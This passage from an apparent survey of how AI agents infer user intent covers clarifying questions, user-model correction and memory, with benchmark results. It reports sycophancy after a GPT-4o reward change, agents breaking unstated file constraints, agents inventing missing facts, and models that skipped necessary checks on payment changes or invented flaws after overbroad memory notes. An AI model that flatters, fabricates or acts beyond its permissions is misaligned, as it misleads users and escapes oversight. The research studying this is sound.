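| Satisfaction before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
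| Real value of the decision (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots equally until they learned what they had bought. CToM predicts the reaction to a draft at exactly this earlier point.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Trials with a small group of users had gone well, as one would expect if users enjoy being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model more and rated its answers higher, but became less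 willing to repair a conflict with another person.

Human ratings may not be the largest source of the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. In three datasets of human preferences, people only slightly favoured the more agreeable answer, and often where agreement was right. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. Training a small model with judge instructions that stressed values like empathy and supportiveness raised it by 3.0 points, compared with instructions that played those values down. The researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so other instructions may be harmless. But MetaMind has both risk factors,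 because it keeps a memory of the user and emphasises empathy.

CToM's defence against sycophancy is that its reward contains no term for user satisfaction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the answers that earn high rewards. That can easily happen when the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five such reward models and found that all of them still favoured agreement with a user's wrong answer, even on questions where they otherwise ranked the right answer first. In CToM's maths training, by contrast, a wrong answer earns nothing for task success, however much the user likes it. The simulated user also has the correct answer, so its approval is evidence that a reply is right. The word rules found dissatisfaction in 95.6% of its replies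 to wrong answers and 19.6% of its replies to right ones.

This is a good answer for tasks with an answer key. It is weaker for writing tasks, where the reward measures resemblance to one existing article, and it cannot be used for the novelist's question or for "It's cold in here". The stopping rule also stays in place after training. If flattery pleases real users and the model predicts their reactions well, the loop will hold back honest drafts even though no reward ever favoured flattery.

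User satisfaction is also a poor guide when the user cannot see what the agent did. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small models serve simulated airline and shop customers, and trained them every night on the conversations that seemed to have ended well. A separate model chose these conversations from the customers' closing messages. Kongsilp reports that it read the messages correctly, yet about 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights. The agent did not do so, but the customer could not see the booking database and thanked it warmly. If CToM had correctly predicted that reply, it would have sent the draft.

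Liang and colleagues' method suggests a way to partly remedy this by predicting the user's reaction to the outcome as well as to the message. The heating agent would then have to consider what the man will say when his gas bill arrives. It could forecast the bill quite accurately, since that depends mostly on the thermostat and the price of gas, but it would still have to guess how much he would mind paying it.

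## Asking the user

The heating agent could ask the man how much he would mind a higher gas bill instead of guessing. His answer would be evidence of his actual intent before the agent had spent any of his money. But each question takes his time and attention, and an agent that asked about everything would leave him doing most of the work.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's best hypothesis is right, $L$ the loss if it acts on a wrong one, and $c$ the cost of asking. If the agent acts without asking, its expected loss is $(1-p)L$. If it asks and gets a clear and true answer, it pays $c$ and then acts correctly. It should therefore ask when

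$$(1-p)\,L > c .$$

If a mistake has a loss of $L = 10$ and asking has a loss of $c = 1$, an agent that is 70% sure of the user's intent ($p = 0.7$) should ask, because acting has an expected loss of 3. At $p = 0.95$, the expected loss from acting falls to 0.5, so the agent should act. The break-even point is $p = 1 - c/L$, which is 0.9 here. If $L$ were 100, the agent would need to be 99% sure before acting.

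The user's answer may not settle what they want. If it does so only a fraction $r$ of the time, and the agent otherwise falls back on its first guess, asking saves $r(1-p)L$ on average. At $p = 0.7$, the question is worth asking only if $r$ is above one third. For a user who usually answers "whatever you think", $r$ may be lower than that.

A user might answer like this for different reasons. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 interactive AI systems and separates details the user does not care about, details they have settled but not mentioned, and details they have yet to decide. "What temperature would you like?" is a good question if the man has 18 degrees in mind. If anything from 17 to 20 would suit him, the question wastes his time. If he has never thought about it, he will probably find it easier to choose between two temperatures with their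 prices.

Miscalibration can also make an agent choose wrongly between acting and asking. If it reports 0.95 confidence but is right only 70% of the time, it will act and lose 3 on average, when asking would have lost only 1. If it reports 0.7 but is right 95% of the time, it will ask and lose 1, when acting would have lost only 0.5 on average. A needless question can waste at most $c$, while failing to ask can waste up to $L - c$, or 9 in this example. Since models tend to be overconfident, the threshold should probably be somewhat above 0.9.

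The rule also assumes that the agent would otherwise act on its best hypothesis. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use a more general definition of what a question $a$ is worth after a conversation $h$:

$$V(a\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,a,o]\Big]-\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h],$$

where $o$ is the user's answer, $y$ is what the agent then does and $U$ is how much the user values it.

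In the earlier example, turning up the thermostat is worth 1 if the man wants heat (probability 0.55) and 0 if he doesn't, while bringing a blanket is worth 0.8 either way. An agent that asks can choose the better action each time, which is worth $0.55 \times 1 + 0.45 \times 0.8 = 0.91$. Without asking, it can get 0.8 from the blanket, so the question is worth 0.11. An agent that compared asking only with turning up the thermostat would value the question at 0.36, so having a safe action available can make a question unnecessary.

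### Doubt about the user and doubt about the world

The user is not always the right source for missing information. If a customer asks an airline's agent for a later flight, only she knows what she means by "later", but the agent can look up her ticket number itself. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated shop and airline customers, in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* The information at issue concerned the world, such as records and company rules, in 89.1% of steps and the user in 10.9%.

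Their system, PROUR, splits the agent's uncertainty about its next action into these two parts. A model guesses the user's goal $K = 5$ times, independently. For each guess $k$ it estimates a probability distribution $p_k$ over possible next actions, and the program averages these into $\bar p$. Writing $H$ for entropy, it computes

$$D_{\text{user}} = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k), \qquad D_{\text{world}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k).$$

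$D_{\text{user}}$ is high when different goals call for different actions. $D_{\text{world}}$ is high when the agent would not know what to do even if it were sure of the goal. PROUR asks the user if $D_{\text{user}}$ is above 0.25. Otherwise, it looks things up with read-only tools if $D_{\text{world}}$ is above 0.20. If neither is above its threshold, it acts. It checks $D_{\text{user}}$ first because what it needs to look up may depend on the goal.

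Suppose three of the five guesses about the man are that he wants heat, two are that he wants to save money, and each goal points to one clear action. Then $D_{\text{user}}$ is 0.67 and $D_{\text{world}}$ is 0, so PROUR asks him. If all five guesses are that he wants heat but the agent can't tell which of two radiators is in his room, $D_{\text{user}}$ is 0 and $D_{\text{world}}$ is 0.69, so it checks the heating system.

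PROUR sensibly ignores differences between goals that lead to the same action. But if all five guesses are that the user wants heat and there is only one radiator, both numbers are 0 and it turns up the heating without asking. AutoToM had the same weakness, because a goal the model never generates cannot raise its uncertainty.

A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, writes the questions and look-up requests. Li and colleagues trained it on 500 shop conversations, with the reward

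$$R = \ell(Y\mid h,Q,A)-\ell(Y\mid h),$$

where $Q$ is the query, $A$ the answer and $\ell$ the average log-probability per token. For questions to the user, $Y$ is the user's true goal. For look-ups, it is the next action in a reference solution. A query therefore earns a reward if its answer makes the right goal or action easier to predict.

With Qwen3-8B as the agent, these were the success rates on new tasks:

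| Version | Shop (%) | Airline (%) | Average (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Questions only | 24.3 | 26.0 | 25.2 | 23.2 |
| Look-ups only | 15.7 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 30.7 |
| A prompted model chooses | 23.5 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 27.0 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 21.3 |

There were only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, so PROUR's 3-point lead over questions alone could be due to chance. Its lead of nearly 11 points over the agent alone is less likely to be. A stronger agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved from 37.1% to 48.2%, but it reached 46.9% when an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the queries, so routing seems to have helped that agent much more than training did.

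### Learning which questions to ask

It is hard to measure how much a question burdens the user, so designers can limit the number of questions instead. The agent then has to decide which questions matter most. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The wood of the table matters a lot if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, and the food probably matters less.

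They trained Qwen3-8B to ask better questions about pictures:

1. A model splits a very detailed description of a photograph into separate details.
2. The program hides between 1 and 15 of them, favouring important ones, and a model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request.
3. The assistant asks one question per hidden detail, though it does not know how many there are. A simulated user who has the full description answers only what the assistant asks.
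4. The assistant writes its own full description of the picture. A judge model measures the share of hidden details it contains, and this share is the reward.
5. The program compares 32 runs of each request and favours the better ones, as in CToM's training.

The assistant earns little credit for details it could guess without asking, because each run is compared with other runs of the same request, and most of the 32 will include those details.

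On 78 new requests, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so training had improved their questions rather than their guesses. Asking helps only if the request leaves something out. When Zeng and colleagues rewarded CToM for varying its actions, it asked more questions and did worse on fully stated maths problems.

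The researchers also trained a version with impatient simulated users, who could stop answering at any point, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first. But when tested with impatient users, it recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with patient users. Training had rewarded the assistants for good questions but had never let them choose when to stop. When they were allowed to choose, they asked fewer questions on average and recovered 7 to 13 points less.

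In a preregistered study, 76 people each saw six photographs and tried to get an image generator to reproduce them. They wrote a request, answered up to 15 questions and stopped whenever they liked. The averages per picture were:

| Measure | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time (seconds) | 534 | 440 |
| Words read and written in the exchange | 195 | 267 |
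| Gain in similarity, description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, image | 0.0085 | 0.016 |

The last two rows show how much closer the questions brought the result to the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The gains roughly doubled but remained small, and greater similarity does not necessarily mean that people were more satisfied. The participants also had the photograph in front of them, so they could look up every answer. Someone still deciding what picture she wants would find the same questions harder.

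### How often agents ask

Most agents rarely ask the user for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used versions of 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a shared directory, in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. It ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked with the average result for the same model and harness on the complete task.

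| Version of the task | Asked (%) | Finished (%) | Finished within the constraints (%) | Same, estimated with replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 77.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 31.8 | 13.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7 | 30.4 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 15.6 | 21.0 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8 | 72.3 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
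| Constraints missing | 4.9 | 77.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

The agents asked the user in about 14% of the incomplete versions. The estimates in the last column are probably optimistic, because they assume that one question brings out all the missing information.

The agents asked least when the constraints were missing. They finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but broke a constraint every time, for example by opening files that were off limits. This result is partly due to the design of the test, which held agents to rules it had not given them. But users also leave out such rules, and because nothing in the request shows that a rule is missing, the agent's $p$ stays high and it acts without asking.

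How often agents asked the user depended more on the harness than on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 3.0% in one called OpenClaw. Averaged over models, the rate was 26.6% in NullClaw and between 8.5% and 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Averaged over harnesses, the models' rates ranged from 6.8% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 18.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A developer who wants an agent to ask more may therefore not need a different model.

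In their study of deep research agents, Wen and colleagues also counted how often agents stated an assumption and carried on. These are the results on the ResearchQA question set after the researchers removed all the important details they could. The score is the share of the full question's requirements that the answer met.

| Agent | Asked (%) | Stated an assumption (%) | Showed no sign of noticing (%) | Score, full question | Score, trimmed question |
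|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 | 0.791 | 0.294 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 | 0.610 | 0.215 |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 | 0.840 | 0.334 |

One question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

Stating an assumption did not prevent the loss. In three of the four kinds of trimmed question, answers with a stated assumption lost more than answers that showed no sign of noticing the gap. This doesn't mean that stating assumptions is harmful, since agents may be more likely to notice the gaps that are hardest to fill. The score also covers only the first answer, so it leaves out the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that the reader can correct it.

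*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more encouragement to ask, with prompts that included examples of messaging the user. Its 516 tasks take place in simulated everyday apps, and nearly all depend on something only the user knows. For instance, an agent told to return "the shirt I bought last week" may find several shirts. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks while asking everything it needed to. The same kind of agent with GPT-5.5 did so for 41.8%.

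The GPT-5.5 agent completed 78.1% of tasks when it was given all the user's answers in advance, and 12.8% when the simulated user refused to answer. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in getting the answers and using them, although the 41.8% figure is slightly stricter because it counts only tasks in which the agent also asked every necessary question.

Asking more questions would not necessarily have helped, since more than half of the questions agents asked on failed tasks were unnecessary. They asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary ones. Some agents noticed that a fact was missing and made it up. Others asked so vaguely that the user couldn't help, or got a good answer and then forgot an earlier requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the success rates are probably out of date.

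### Asking for approval

An agent can also show the user what it has inferred and ask whether the inference is right. Users can check a restated goal most quickly, but it may repeat the words that caused the misunderstanding. The bank customer whose chatbot emptied her account would have approved "You want me to pay your rent," but she would have objected to a plan to pay it today from her checking account.

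Agents are better at checking with the user when the user has said in advance when to do so. In some AppWorld-UL tasks, the user wants to be consulted under a stated condition, such as when a payment does not match the price of an order. The agent with Qwen 3.7 Max completed 67.7% of these tasks, but only 33.3% of tasks where it had to notice an ambiguity by itself. Asking for consent before every change is less effective. In Li and colleagues' test, a system called SABER that did this succeeded on 20.9% of tasks, compared with 17.4% for the agent alone, but needed 34.4 steps instead of 28.9.

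Programmers can approve test cases, which are more concrete than a plan. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes TiCoder, which has a language model write several versions of a program and several tests, each pairing an input with an expected output. TiCoder runs every version on every test. If $G^+$ is the set of versions that pass a test and $G^-$ the set that fail it, the test's score is

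$$s = \frac{\min(|G^+|,|G^-|)}{\max(|G^+|,|G^-|)}.$$

TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score and asks whether a correct program should pass it. It then discards the versions of the program whose results don't match the answer. A test that splits the versions evenly scores 1 and removes half of them whatever the answer, while a test that they all pass scores 0. UKA looks for revealing replies in much the same way, but it has to predict how a person would react, whereas TiCoder can run the code.

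*Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks for the shared elements of two lists. If both lists contain the number 3 twice, the result could include it once or twice. She may never have thought about this, but she can easily choose when she sees a test.

In a study of TiCoder, 15 people did three tasks, each of which involved finding the correct program, if there was one, among five suggestions. They chose correctly 40% of the time with no tests, 84% after judging two tests, and 64% after writing the expected outputs themselves. Only the difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant. Judging tests also reduced the mental effort they reported, from 45 to 28 out of 100. *Intent Formalization* calls the participants professional developers, but ten of the 15 were academics. The researchers gave participants the task descriptions and picked tests that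 would each expose at least one faulty program, so TiCoder may help less in ordinary work.

The participants in the TiCoder study were on a video call with the researchers and had good reason to read each test. Users of Claude Code, by contrast, stopped paying attention to what they approved. An earlier paper on TiCoder suggests what unread approvals could do, which the study did not measure. In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first test that TiCoder proposed matched the user's intent on 61% of problems in one set and 73% in another. A user who approved the first test without reading it would have been wrong on up to 39% of the problems in the first set. When a user approves a wrong test, TiCoder discards every program that does what the user wanted. Today's models probably write better tests, but approving a wrong one would still have this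 effect.

An agent should also give less weight to an approval when the user may not have read the question carefully. Suppose the agent's hypothesis has a probability of 0.7, and the user always approves a right hypothesis but reads carefully enough to reject a wrong one only half the time. After an approval, the probability is $0.7/(0.7 + 0.3\times 0.5) \approx 0.82$, whereas an agent that treated the approval as conclusive would put it at 1. With $L = 10$ and $c = 1$, the expected loss is still about 1.8, so under the rule the agent should ask again. But people are likely to read questions less carefully as the agent asks more of them.

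It might help to ask questions that the user can't answer with just "yes". For example, "18 degrees, or 22 for about two pounds more a day?" makes the user consider the difference. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, similarly proposes comparing targeted questions with asking for approval of every test.

### When the user is mistaken

A user can answer a question carefully and honestly and still mislead the agent. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who sees an error about a missing module and asks the agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. If the agent asks "Shall I reinstall it?", the programmer will say yes, and the error will come back. PROUR might not ask anything, because every plausible guess about the programmer's goal could lead to the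 same reinstallation.

In an exploratory analysis of real coding conversations, Ruan and colleagues judged about 47% of users' instructions incomplete or incorrect for the user's goal. The agents recognised the problem and adapted in 19.1% of these cases. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites other work in which tool-using models often accepted users' misinformed claims.

The BASIS test consists of 390 invented scenarios in which the user holds a false belief. The researchers first asked models simply to help the user. They then asked them to infer what the user believed, along with the user's background, and to use both in the solution. In a further condition, the models also saw ten turns of earlier conversation. A judge model scored the solutions out of 100, and these are averages over the four subject areas:

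| Model | Asked to help | Asked to infer the belief first | Same, with ten earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |

GPT-5.6-Sol scored only 26.0 with an ordinary instruction to think step by step, so longer reasoning does not explain its gain from inferring the belief. The earlier conversation helped every model more than the instruction did. However, a language model wrote these conversations, and the researchers filtered them to ensure they contained enough clues, so real conversations would probably help less.

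Every user in BASIS is mistaken, so the test cannot detect a model that assumes all users are mistaken. But roughly half of the real coding instructions were sound, and a programmer who has correctly diagnosed a missing package would not want to have to defend the diagnosis.

The agent can avoid much of this by checking the facts before it asks. PROUR asks the user first, since the goal may determine what to look up, but listing the installed packages takes a moment and changes nothing. The agent could then ask, "The package is installed, but your program is using a different environment. Shall I switch it?" With the missing fact, the programmer can give a more useful answer.

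## Revising the user model after corrections

When a user corrects an agent that has misread them and acted on it, the correction is usually good evidence of what they want, because they have seen the result. The agent still has to work out which of its beliefs to change and how widely the change should apply.

SAMI, a social agent at Georgia Tech, deals with a simple version of this problem. Over ten semesters it has served more than 11,000 users in the university's online master's programme in computer science. It reads students' introductory posts, uses ChatGPT to pick out places, hobbies and academic interests, stores these in a database, and recommends classmates who have something in common.

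Students often asked for changes to what SAMI had stored. Kim, Islam and Goel (2026), in *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents*, sorted 32 issues logged over those semesters. They fixed some by ordinary reprogramming, such as matches between students who shared only the course that everyone on the forum was taking. The remaining issues were of four kinds: SAMI stored a fact that was not in the post, missed one that was, or misunderstood one, or the student's circumstances had changed. To handle these, they gave SAMI a metacognitive layer above the cognitive layer that does its ordinary work.

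### Tracing an error to a step

The upper layer contains a Task-Method-Knowledge model, which describes how SAMI works. Tasks are SAMI's goals, methods are how it achieves them, and knowledge is the information it uses. Each task has an entry that lists its description, inputs, outputs, and method. For example, the entry for extracting details from a post lists ChatGPT as the method.

Suppose a student writes, "I am an AI researcher in Atlanta, but I was born in Seoul." SAMI records Seoul as her current location and recommends classmates accordingly. She replies, "I am not in Seoul. I am in Atlanta." SAMI classifies this as a request for a revision, and the upper layer takes over:

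1. It extracts the details at issue from her reply, Seoul and Atlanta.
2. It compares the reply with the description of every task and picks the most similar one, here the extraction of details. If none is similar enough, it stops.
3. It fetches her stored data and original post, and ChatGPT classifies the error, here as a misinterpretation.
4. It looks up the task in a library of revision functions and runs the one it finds, which replaces Seoul with Atlanta.
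5. It combines its notes from each step into an explanation for her.

*ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), includes the explanation. SAMI tells the student that it mistook her birthplace for her current location when extracting details from her post, and that it has replaced Seoul with Atlanta.

MIDCA's upper loop also consults a library of known failures, but it responds only when one of its own expectations fails, whereas SAMI responds when a user has noticed a mistake. SAMI then changes only what it has stored about this student, not the extraction step, so it may make the same mistake with the next student who mentions a birthplace.

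Kim and colleagues tested the upper layer on 20 cases, five of each kind. They took real student data, inserted an error where needed, and wrote a short complaint such as "I don't live in New York." SAMI identified the right task and type of error in 15 cases, revised the data correctly in 18, and gave an explanation the researchers judged correct and complete in all 20. All three succeeded in 15 cases.

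The scores imply that SAMI made the right revision in three of the five cases it misdiagnosed. They also imply that an explanation could pass when the diagnosis was wrong, so the researchers presumably judged whether the explanation matched what SAMI had done. All four kinds of error belong to the same task, so the test gives little evidence that the model can find the faulty step among several.

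Most of the misdiagnoses followed very brief complaints, such as "It's ML for Trading". In a preliminary analysis with more detailed complaints, all 20 cases succeeded. Kim and colleagues planned to introduce the upper layer in spring 2026, in a course with more than 500 students, so the 11,000 users used SAMI without it.

### Inferring the requirement behind a complaint

The student from Seoul told SAMI exactly what to store, but many corrections are less specific. In *LiveAsset*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 331 messages in which people corrected or clarified a coding agent's work. In 135 of them (41%), the person named a problem without saying what result they wanted.

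The LiveAsset system compares the work before and after each correction and infers the requirement behind it. In one example, an agent writes a product review script about a hair styler that dries and styles at the same time. The user asks how this helps on busy mornings, and the next draft explains that it removes a step from the routine. LiveAsset infers that such scripts should connect features to the user's routine. The user then asks the agent to keep this explanation but objects to a claim about time saved, which nobody has measured. LiveAsset keeps the earlier requirement and adds that scripts should use a placeholder when the time saved is unknown.

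The stored result has three parts. The first is an explanation of the context and the reason for the requirements, in this case, that personal claims in a review should reflect real experience. The second is a list of requirements that a program can check. The third is a set of facts with quotations from the user, including that the user has busy mornings and has not timed the styler.

When the user later asks for a 30-second review of the same styler, LiveAsset recognises the situation and gives the agent all of this at the start. A checker uses the explanation to decide whether each requirement applies, then marks it as met, unmet or not applicable. If the draft still includes "I save 10 min", the checker finds the claim unsupported and sends the draft back with instructions to insert the placeholder and keep the part about the routine. Revision stops when no requirement is unmet or when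 another attempt does not increase the number met.

This is a better standard than the one in MetaMind's reply check, because it comes from something the user objected to and not from a hypothesis the model has just written. But part of the evidence is the agent's own revision, which might have satisfied the user for several reasons. Suppose the man in the cold room asks what the heating will cost, and the agent turns it back down to 17 and suggests closing the curtains. He says that's better. His requirement could be to keep the room at 17, to avoid raising the bill, or to mention the price before changing anything. All three are consistent with his reply, but they would call for different actions on a night when his grandchildren are staying.

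LiveAsset also runs its check after the agent's tools have acted but before the user sees the reply. The check can stop a false claim in a script, but if the agent ignored the stored requirement at the start, the check would find the mistake only after the agent had turned up the heating.

### What LiveAsset adds to a transcript

In the experiments, simulated users who had access to each benchmark's scoring criteria corrected the agent over several turns. The agent then faced either the same request again, from a fresh start, or a related but different task. The rival methods used the same corrections. One put the complete transcript in the prompt, Skill turned it into written instructions, Mem0 retrieved short memories, and TellOnce compiled the corrections into rules. With GPT-6 Luna as the agent, the scores out of 100 were:

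| Method | π-Bench (same task) | PERMA (same task) | Vita (same task) | PAST-Bench (new tasks) | SkillEvolBench (new tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier corrections | 21.8 | 13.2 | 22.8 | 64.1 | 81.5 |
| Complete transcript | 80.1 | 88.1 | 78.9 | 93.3 | 85.7 |
| Skill | 55.4 | 70.4 | 73.3 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| Mem0 | 60.7 | 84.8 | 68.9 | 89.8 | 83.2 |
| TellOnce | 73.8 | 88.2 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 80.6 |
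| LiveAsset | 92.5 | 95.4 | 89.8 | 95.6 | 86.1 |

The same-task columns show the share of requirements revealed in earlier interactions that the agent met. LiveAsset clearly scores highest there, although the complete transcript provides most of the gain over having no corrections. On new tasks, LiveAsset leads the transcript by only 2.3 and 0.4 points. With DeepSeek V4.1-Flash as the agent, the transcript scores higher on PAST-Bench, 95.7 to 86.6. With both models, the transcript also scores higher on completing PERMA's shopping and travel tasks, which is separate from meeting the requirements learned from corrections. So there is good evidence that LiveAsset helps an agent meet requirements it has already been taught, but much weaker evidence that its lessons carry over to new tasks better than the transcript does.

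But a transcript gets longer with every correction, so it would eventually become impractical. With GPT-6 Luna, LiveAsset already used fewer tokens per run than the transcript (206,000 against 293,000), though with DeepSeek it used more.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the same-task tests on both models with parts of the system removed. Removing the explanations of context and reason lowered the share of requirements met by 3.4 to 13.7 points, the largest drop in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. When LiveAsset learned from only the user's side, without the agent's replies and files, the share fell by 2.3 to 8.8 points. Turning off the later check lowered it by 0.9 to 9.2 points. Comparing the work before and after a correction therefore helps, but recording when and why a requirement applies seems to matter more.

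The checker's main weakness was missing problems. In a closer analysis of 20 π-Bench tasks, the published percentages imply that LiveAsset's first drafts failed 30 requirements. The checker caught 19 of these failures, and the agent then fixed 18 of those 19.

All these users were simulated, and their corrections came from the same criteria later used for scoring. The experiments therefore don't show how often LiveAsset would infer the wrong requirement from a real person who complains vaguely and then accepts whatever it produces next.

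### Profiles that change a little at a time

SAMI replaces a fact and LiveAsset refines a requirement. MetaMind instead keeps a "social memory" of a user's tendencies. It starts from the setting, the relationship between the speakers, and cultural expectations. After each message, it adds

$$h' = B \cup D \cup (E \cap P),$$

where $B$, $D$ and $E$ are the beliefs, desires and emotions it infers from that message, and $P$ is the set of emotions that have recurred over the whole interaction.

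An emotion enters the memory only if it fits a recurring pattern, while beliefs and desires enter after a single message. The requirement for emotions guards against recording one bad evening as a trait, but a desire can be just as temporary. If a user says once that he wants the room warmer, the system stores that desire as part of a lasting description of him.

If a reply fails, MetaMind turns the criticism, such as "overly formal tone", into an emotional pattern. If that pattern contradicts one already in memory, MetaMind lowers the old pattern's weight, though Zhang and colleagues do not specify by how much. Otherwise, it adds the new pattern. Lowering a weight suits a tendency, because someone who usually likes jokes may not want one today, but it is a poor way to correct a fact. If a student lives in Atlanta, lowering the weight of an entry that places her in Seoul leaves the error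 in memory.

Either a user's complaint or a low score from MetaMind's own reply check can trigger this correction. When a low score triggers it, the system revises its user model without new evidence from the user. Removing the memory lowered MetaMind's scores in its ablations, but that does not test whether the correction rule works.

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assigns user modelling to a separate agent. A coding agent can consult it when an instruction such as "implement a web scraper" leaves the developer's preferred library unclear. The modelling agent's memory has three tiers: complete records of past sessions, an analysis of each one, and an overall profile of the developer's coding preferences and communication style. During a session, the modelling agent reads the profile, searches the lower tiers and makes suggestions. Afterwards, it analyses the session and adds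 or removes profile entries. Because the original sessions remain available, it could in principle trace a doubtful entry back to what the developer wrote. Bloom, which stored facts after failed predictions, had no comparable procedure for removing false ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested ToM-SWE on 500 programming problems, which they reworded as vague requests. Simulated developers with 15 profiles answered the agents' questions, and the agents had access to each developer's past sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4, ToM-SWE solved 59.7% of the problems, compared with 18.1% for the same coding agent without ToM-SWE. (The figures in the paper's introduction are 57.4% and 13.5%.) Letting the coding agent search past sessions by itself helped much less, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%.

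The 41.6-point gain probably has less to do with coding preferences than it seems. Success meant passing the original tests for each problem, which do not depend on whether a developer likes short commit messages. But some of the simulated developers answered only the first of several questions, or refused to answer any once work had begun. An agent with a profile of such a developer can plan for this by asking one short question at the start, which gets it the missing details of the bug. On a similar benchmark without these personalities or any history, the ordinary agent solved 51.9% of problems and ToM-SWE solved 63.4%. Learning how to question someone is useful, but real developers may be less rigid than the simulated ones.

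Seventeen developers also used ToM-SWE in their daily work for three weeks. They accepted 74.1% of its 174 suggestions outright and another 12.1% with changes. The study had no control group, and developers can accept sensible general advice, such as adding a test for a new function, even if the profile is wrong. In a sample of 50 suggestions, the agent's confidence was typically 90% to 95% for successful ones and often lower, for example 70%, for failures.

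### When one remark becomes a rule

A model can draw too broad a lesson from a correct correction. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The model then wrote a note for future sessions, such as "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

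If $\text{sc}(H)$ is the set of situations in which the lesson from an interaction $H$ is justified, and $\text{sc}(m)$ is the set that the note $m$ covers, the note is too broad when

$$\text{sc}(m) \setminus \text{sc}(H) \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, when it covers some situation the user's remark did not. A judge model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average on a five-level scale.

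The notes then affected how the models handled simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing a payment account. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

Storing the user's exact words reduces the problem but does not remove it. When the models had the original transcript instead of a note, the rates were still between 10% and 60%, because a model can overgeneralise when reading a memory as well as when writing one. This is a reason to record when a requirement applies, as LiveAsset does, though that record may not be enough.

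An agent can also apply complaints about its manner too broadly. In another experiment, users described being hurt by feedback that had failed to point out their errors. When given notes from these conversations, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%, although the users had wanted to hear only about real mistakes.

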